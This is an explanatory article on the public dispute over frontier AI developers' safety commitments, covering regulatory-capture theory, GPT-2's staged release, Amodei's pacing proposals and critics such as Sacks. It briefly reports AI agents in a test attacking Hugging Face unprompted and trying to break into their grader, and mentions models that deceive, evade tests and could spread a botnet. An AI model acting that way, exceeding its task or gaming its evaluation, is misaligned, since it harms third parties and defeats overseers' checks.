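# Is AI safety work caution, delay or self-interest? The public dispute over AI developers' safety commitments

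## What the dispute is about and how it began

AI safety is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Alignment is the part that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of this work happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies say their own products could become dangerous. They test and restrict them, sometimes delay or withhold their release, and ask governments for laws.

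People have disagreed since 2019 about how to interpret AI developers' safety commitments. Some accept the companies' account of them. Others see bureaucratic delay, or an attempt to secure rules that only large companies can meet. Some critics think the commitments help the companies avoid binding law, while others believe the companies are sincere but find their precautions far too weak for the danger they describe.

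### What safety teams do

Developers learn what a new model can do largely by testing it. Before a release, safety staff test for dangerous abilities, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also try to get past the model's refusals with cleverly worded requests. Developers train the model further by rewarding answers that people judge helpful and harmless. They add safeguards, such as a second program that screens requests and answers for signs of weapons work. They can also give a few vetted users access first, then widen it as they learn what those users do with the model.

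A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The commitments are usually conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. The company itself writes the conditions, runs most of the tests and judges the results, and it can rewrite the policy later.

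### Three kinds of delay

Critics and defenders both talk about delay, and they often mean different things by it.

A company can postpone its own model while it tests or adds safeguards. Much of the burden falls on the company and on customers who wanted the model earlier, and competitors are free to continue their own work.

A law can make every company wait before releasing a model. The strictest version is pre-release approval, which requires a public or licensed body to approve each model first. A company that asks for such a law gives up less than one that waits alone, because its competitors must wait too. It may gain if smaller rivals find the procedure harder than it does.

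A company's safety promises can also delay legislation without delaying the release of any model. Legislators may see a published framework or a signed pledge, conclude that the problem is being handled, and postpone legislating for another year.

The critics disagree about regulation. Some object that safety work slows useful technology or leads to rules that favour large companies, and they mostly want fewer or lighter rules. Others object that developers' promises postpone binding law, and they want more of it sooner.

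Both complaints can still be true of a single statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law article sceptical of nearly all technology-specific legislation, gives California's 2018 consumer privacy law as an example. A property developer had financed a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights. Legislators hurried through their own statute to head it off, using some language from lobbyists, who softened its requirements. Its compliance costs fell on everyone, but large firms could absorb them more easily than small ones. On this account, the industry escaped a stricter law, and its largest firms gained an advantage over the rest.

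### Capture, and Baptists and bootleggers

Economists call the danger here regulatory capture, which means that regulation comes to serve the industry it governs, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The classic statement is by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in his article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works primarily for their benefit.

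His reasoning starts from the state's power to compel. An industry with political influence could ask for a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Comparing states in the early 1930s, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had many trucks, where rail hauls were long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where roads were good. The last result fits a public concern about road damage, so his own data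 show that both private and public interests shaped the limits.

Later scholars have thought the thesis too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Moss and Carpenter, writing on how to prevent capture, conclude that capture is not absolute and varies in kind. Stigler himself observed that small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market, a complication that bears on AI. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Official procedure also burdens the regulated industry, including through delay. The theory therefore does not predict that the biggest firms always win, and a charge of capture needs evidence about the particular rule.

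Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006), quoted by Dickinson, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "regulatory capture". The broad sense covers any way special interests influence what the state does, while the narrow sense refers to regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them. Disputes about AI usually involve the broad sense, because much of the argument is about what a future law should contain, before any agency exists to capture.

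Neither sense requires bribery or lying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a centralised government regulator, grants that the process "need not be a corrupt one". It adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new ones to keep competitors out. Dickinson describes how capture can happen innocently. Legislators ask the companies for advice because the companies know more about the technology. The companies recommend standards that resemble their own internal practices, and competitors with fewer resources struggle to comply.

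The image most often borrowed in the AI debate comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he began reviewing proposed federal regulations and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also support them because the closures bring them customers. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer.

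A sincere motive therefore does not rule out capture. The Baptists mean what they say, and the bootleggers still make money. Similarly, a company whose leaders honestly fear their own models may help write a law that hurts its competitors. A self-interested motive also does not make a warning false. Finding out whether alcohol is harmful requires studying alcohol, not bootleggers' profits. The same holds for opponents of a rule. A company that would save money without the rule may side with researchers who care about open science, and its savings do not prove those researchers wrong.

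### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity-seeking

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects it produced reasonable samples about half the time. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It hoped this would allow time for discussion, but it called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway.

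VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, objected that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying it. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad.

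Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, tried to work out how much time OpenAI's decision to withhold the model gave others to prepare. He estimated that training a similar model in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He concluded that the world had at least a couple of months, which he thought worth having. But a foreign power planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while many of the small groups that might build defences could not. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

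In May 2019 OpenAI began what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of its model at intervals and sharing the largest with selected partners. By the time it released a half-size version in August, outsiders had built copies of the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported reactions. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, said that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one.

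OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version already public. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

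One would expect nine months without known misuse whether the danger was small or the delay had worked. The second explanation seems less likely, since a nearly as convincing version had been public since August and copies were in circulation. The episode settles very little about motive. OpenAI got a great deal of attention, but it had no commercial product to hold back at the time, so its caution cost it little revenue and is poor evidence of whether it was sincere.

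### From licensing to "opportunity"

The dispute spread beyond the research community after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) cites reports that the chatbot gained over 100 million users within a few months. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license work on models above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences where necessary. He said that the pressure should fall on leading companies such as his own and Google, and that the rules should leave room for small firms and open-source developers. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included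 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, eminent researchers who did not run frontier AI companies.

Licensing controls who can enter a market, which is what Stigler expected industries to want, and critics soon alleged regulatory capture. At the Senate hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favoured regulation, warned that heavy requirements could keep small players out and achieve nothing else. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's research group Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was publishing the weights of its own models at the time and stood to lose from licensing, so Yandle's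 suspicion applies to Meta too.

Governments at first framed their work on AI in terms of safety. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also advised governments to ask whether safety regulation requested by a large incumbent would benefit the public or the incumbent. Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued to test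 models.

As of December 2026, the dispute is much the same as it was in 2019, though the models are far more capable and far more money is involved. Amodei and Clark, whose names are both on the GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Amodei has since written essays in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. California's governor vetoed one frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and legislators have newer proposals to consider. Those who distrust voluntary promises want statutes instead, and those who think the companies are sincere but reckless ask why they keep building what they warn about.

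## The developers' case for slowing down

In two essays published in September and November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the fullest defence of companies that build what they warn about. He argues that developers should keep building frontier models but more slowly than they could, and that the law should require the slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since proposed his own limits. The two disagree about what to limit and, to some extent, about who should set the limit.

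### The Race to the Top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the claim that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, it matters who builds the technology, and a careful company may do more good by taking part than by staying out.

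Amodei calls his theory of how this works the Race to the Top. One company shows that a precaution is practical, and market pressure then pushes its competitors to copy it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. His main example is hiring. Many recruits, he writes, chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

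Amodei's evidence for the hiring effect is his own experience, and he names no company that changed its practices. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but says it could mislead rival companies. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, which gives them a reason to praise the practices Anthropic is proud of. Rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. One public case fits the theory. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. But OpenAI had just had a serious safety incident, so competition for staff was not the only pressure on it.

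Amodei admits that a company in the lead has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz picks up on the footnote because, if Anthropic could set an example from second place, the strategy gives it less reason to compete for first. Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of a commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

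### Why slow down now

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing AI made little sense to him when people proposed it in 2023. His question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models become critically capable, they could greatly reduce the danger.

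He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, describes three stages. In the first, people design the experiments, write the code and judge the results with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of that work under human supervision. Parekh thinks the industry is at this stage now. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

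Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but there is now also some outside evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic withheld a good deal of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

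Amodei's other reason is an incident in July 2026. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't say how he arrived at this estimate, so it is best read as an informed guess. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

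Amodei's phrase "pacing the frontier" was the title of a July 2026 open letter by employees of AI companies, which he links to. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises the September essay, companies would use the time to fix practical weaknesses in monitoring and in the sealed environments where they test models. They would also do more alignment research, improve the methods for seeing what happens inside a model, and build tests that a clever model cannot evade.

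Amodei still rejects a full pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that a pause would delay or forfeit large benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If Amodei would, the obstacle is diplomacy, and if not, his case against a pause depends on the benefits and on his confidence that safe development is possible.

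### The five principles

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. The November essay outlines a law based on the domestic part. According to Diario TI, the law would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones.

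It would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, not only when it releases one. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The earlier trigger reflects Amodei's concerns. The Hugging Face attack happened in a test, and a model can help build its successor without any customer using it, so a law that covered only releases would miss both. Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic already prepares one document for SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

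The next principle is mandatory testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei had argued for much of this in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he complained that legislation moves far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and said that stricter rules might have to follow. In November he proposed extending regulators' authority beyond finished products to work inside the company.

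Every frontier company would also have to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to its models, staff and processes. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. NDTV Profit reports that under the September version, the evaluators could enter offices, use internal systems, read internal risk assessments and publish what they found, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. The rest of the scheme depends on these evaluators, because without them outsiders could not check whether a company was keeping its promise to go slowly.

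The most novel proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. In the meantime, the company could use the new model for safety work and do ordinary research with its older models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of models takes six months to build, and that each generation helps to build the next in half the time. The build times would be six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so any number of generations would arrive within a year. With a 90-day wait each time a new model takes over the work, the nine handovers between ten generations would add about 27 months. People could use each wait to examine the new model before it began to shape its successor.

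The boundary between safety work and capability work will be hard to police, because much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A company could therefore describe capability work as safety work. In September, according to NDTV Profit's summary, Amodei himself said that developers might find it easier to get round limits on using AI to improve AI than assessments of how a model behaves. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this if they understood the research well enough to tell the two kinds of work apart.

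The last principle, pacing, would have regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for them.

Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that any such federal law should primarily be a floor, so that states could go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company that harms people through a lack of reasonable care. These conditions bear on the charge of capture, since a company trying to escape regulation would want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state ones and shielded it from lawsuits. But Anthropic's lobbying may not match the essay. According to Diario TI, TechCrunch recalled that a draft bill from Anthropic that would override state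 laws had become known in October. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its essays propose.

### Altman's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI while limiting how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their two principles. The first is that the permitted gap between machines and people should widen as safety measures earn confidence and as people become more capable. The second is that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman conceded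 that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the near-term part of OpenAI's proposal builds on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much better their monitoring must become before they cross each threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for crossing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

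OpenAI proposes perplexity as a yardstick, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token based on the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Because perplexity is continuous, it can show small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But a fair comparison must use the same text and adjust for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Perplexity also indicates little about how well a model carries out a long task on its own, an ability central to both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. Amodei nevertheless welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

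The two chief executives differ most clearly about a model that is safe by every available test. Under Amodei's principles it could go ahead, because its safety would have kept pace with its capability. Altman and Brockman would hold it back, because they think humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. Their idea is more restrictive in principle, but Amodei's is much closer to something a legislature could enact.

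OpenAI and Amodei also seem to differ about government's role. Diario TI notes that the OpenAI essay relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role, while Amodei wants an agency that can say no. But earlier in the year, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* held that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules, and that no single lab or company should decide the pace. They differ more sharply over state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, found that OpenAI had specified preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the scheme would depend on.

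### Replies to the charge of capture

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared himself to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but AI researchers who turn on the light, he wrote, find real creatures that they do not fully understand. He said he was optimistic about the technology but also deeply afraid of it, and that some people were spending a great deal of money to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. The essay prompted David Sacks to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, and the exchange that followed drew the developers' most direct replies.

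Amodei answered with a public statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense for the company. He made a similar argument in an August 2026 post, saying that Anthropic's proposals burden frontier companies and exempt smaller ones.

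This is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic wants to crush startups in general. Most startups buy access to a model and build a product on it, and Anthropic profits when they do well. It is a weaker answer for startups that train their own large models, because they are future competitors as well as customers. An exemption protects such a startup while it is small but lapses as the startup becomes a threat. An exemption also doesn't settle whether the established companies would influence the agency that sets the thresholds. Clark's point about his opponents' money doesn't prove anything about AI, just as bootleggers' profits don't prove anything about alcohol.

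### Why a company that can slow down alone would want a law

Anthropic can delay its own work without a law. In November it said that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and that, as an experiment, it would observe a 14-day version of the waiting period it has proposed. Amodei's reasons for wanting a law as well concern competition and verification.

Two developers may both prefer slowing down together to racing. If each would gain most by racing while the other waits, neither can rely on the other's promise, and only an enforceable rule will keep them both slow. If each would wait as long as it knew the other was waiting, they mainly need a way to check. Amodei's scheme covers both cases by having evaluators do the checking and a regulator enforce the rules. He says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that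 a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

Some evidence suggests that a developer loses ground to rivals if it slows down alone. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Both companies benefit from appearing to make sacrifices, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than the same claim in a company blog post would.

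The same critic asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay took place, since nobody outside saw the original date and the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. The complaint is fair, and it also supports Amodei's conclusion, because outsiders can verify a delay only if someone has the right to inspect the company.

Competitors cannot simply agree to slow down, because competition law treats many such agreements as collusion. Amodei therefore asks governments to bring the companies together and to allow narrow exemptions for cooperation on safety. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Established companies that wanted less competitive pressure would ask for the same thing. Wanting a law is therefore weak evidence of motive either way, and what the law contains and who enforces it matter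 more.

Even a sincere company could be wrong about what a law would achieve. Slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to build better safeguards and regulators can recognise an unsafe model. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has yet proposed specific thresholds for this. American developers must also stay ahead long enough to use the time. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is sometimes six to twelve months, which is why he pairs domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and on China's remote access to data centres. If Chinese developers get around those controls, each delay uses up part of that lead.

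The whole case also assumes that careful developers can make very powerful AI safe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it and does not explain how Anthropic would learn that the assumption was wrong in time to keep its promise to stop.

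## The case that safety rules mean delay and protect large companies

Amodei's most persistent opponent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until spring 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks thinks an approval agency would delay American developers but not Chinese ones, and would benefit the largest companies. Other opponents of such rules care most about open research. Together, opponents make arguments about approval delays, regulatory capture, the need for permission and open access. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the people who make them disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all.

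### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, made the boldest version of the case in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code and wants nothing. He used Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers to describe the supporters of AI regulation. The Baptists sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from rules that shut out startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to restrain them left them larger.

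His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* added that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. Delay can also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose L people die during a delay whom AI would have saved, and a catastrophe would kill N people. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than L/N. If AI would save a million people a year and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion, a one-year delay would have to lower that chance by more than one in 8,000 to save lives overall. Someone who thinks the danger is even modestly likely, and that delay would help, can therefore accept Andreessen's premise and reject his conclusion. Andreessen can still oppose delay because he thinks the chance of catastrophe is practically zero.

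Andrew Ng's criticism that year was narrower. He told the Australian Financial Review that two bad ideas were merging: that AI could make humanity extinct, and that burdensome licensing would make it safer. He thought that together they would crush innovation, but he also said that thoughtful regulation would be better than none. In a June 2024 letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he argued that laws should govern uses of AI rather than the general technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. The comparison works well for misuse, but less well for a system that, unlike a motor, might do harm nobody asked for.

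### Accelerationists, doomers and decels

The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" around 2010 as a criticism of writers who hoped to get beyond capitalism by intensifying it. In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users adopted it for "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which holds that people should develop technology as fast as possible. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has many members who worry about AI. Supporters of e/acc use the label proudly, and Andreessen endorses accelerationism by name in his manifesto. The label fits others in this camp badly, because Ng wants some regulation and Sacks says companies should slow down if their models frighten them.

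In the 2000s, internet forums used "doomer" for people who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. In the AI debate it means someone who expects the technology to end in catastrophe, and it is usually an insult. The Decoder reported that when a social media user asked Yann LeCun, then at Meta, whether Amodei was a doomer, LeCun said he was, but that he nevertheless kept working on human-level AI. Amodei rejects the word. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that it made him very angry, because his father had died of an illness that became far more curable a few years later. So he agrees with Andreessen that delay can lead to deaths, but still thinks some delay is worth it.

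"Decel", short for decelerationist, came out of e/acc circles, and the people it is aimed at rarely use it for themselves. A newer term is "safetyist". *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that when Sacks was asked on a podcast in November 2026 who the safetyists were, he named effective altruists and groups he said Anthropic had funded for years. All these labels group together people with very different positions. Critics call Amodei a doomer for wanting developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and they use the same word for campaigners who want a permanent ban.

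### The queue

In August 2026 Sacks attacked Amodei's proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "self" in self-regulation was a fig leaf, because the new body would report to the government and approve models before release. He said models would have to wait for testing, as drugs do at the Food and Drug Administration, and China would win. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the same argument from his posts on X, along with his prediction that China would not adopt the same constraints.

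How long developers wait for a result depends on how close the agency is to its limit. In a simple queueing model, where AI models arrive at random and tests vary in length, the average time from submission to result is 1/(μ − λ) months, where λ is the number of models that arrive each month and μ is the number the agency could test. If the agency could test ten a month, results would take about six days on average if five arrived, but a month if nine did. Amodei would cover only frontier companies, which keeps λ small. But if the law defined a frontier model by a fixed level of capability, more developers would reach it every year, and the queue would grow unless the agency's capacity did too.

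By November Sacks had a different worry, which was censorship. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him predicting a federal department of AI that would hold back each model until the developer had dealt with the regulators' concerns. He expected those concerns to include misinformation, which would lead to a censorship state. Hiring more testers would not prevent that, but a statute could limit the agency to listed dangers, such as biological weapons, and let developers appeal. The same article cites a Reuters report that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

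The government has already taken models off the market without any such statute. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not check citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says the government gave it about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. Sacks defended the administration the next day. Someone who fears arbitrary power over models should find this at least as worrying as a queue with published rules.

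### The capture charge

In May 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, Sacks said that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job losses were legitimate concerns, but that Anthropic was exaggerating them without evidence and had an agenda. That October he was more specific. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. In his view, Anthropic frightens the public, governments respond with strict rules, and only Anthropic can easily comply.

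After Amodei's November essay, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. This is a better version of the charge because outsiders can check it by comparing the essay with a draft bill. It resembles the complaint from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks Anthropic's lobbyists ask for too little oversight. Sacks and Bullock could both be right if Anthropic wanted a light federal rule that replaced stricter state laws but was still too expensive for newcomers to comply with.

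The capture charge seems to conflict with Sacks's fear of censorship, because an agency that Anthropic controlled would be unlikely to censor Anthropic's models against its will. Sacks answers that Anthropic and Congress have struck a bargain. He said in November that Congress leaves Anthropic alone because Anthropic is offering it "ultimate power". His only evidence of a bargain was their shared interest, and Congress could have other reasons for its choice of targets.

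Kahn replies that plenty of industries stay competitive under safety rules. Large restaurant chains probably comply more easily than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example is weaker than he suggests, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. With so few possible entrants, a rule that deterred one or two could change the whole market. Regulation might also make the leading companies' position more secure, but the market became concentrated without an approval agency. Sacks himself told Bloomberg in September that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly, according to the Chinese site ifeng.

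### Open access

Sacks wrote in August that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". LeCun has argued for openness for longer and in more detail than Sacks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. After twelve years at Meta, he founded AMI Labs in Paris, which is developing an alternative to language models and so competes with the companies he criticises.

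LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so he cares who controls them. In an October 2023 post on X, he wrote that if regulation ended open-source AI, a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control everyone's "digital diet", which would harm democracy and cultural diversity. A university or a small country can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it to a local language and study it without asking anyone's permission.

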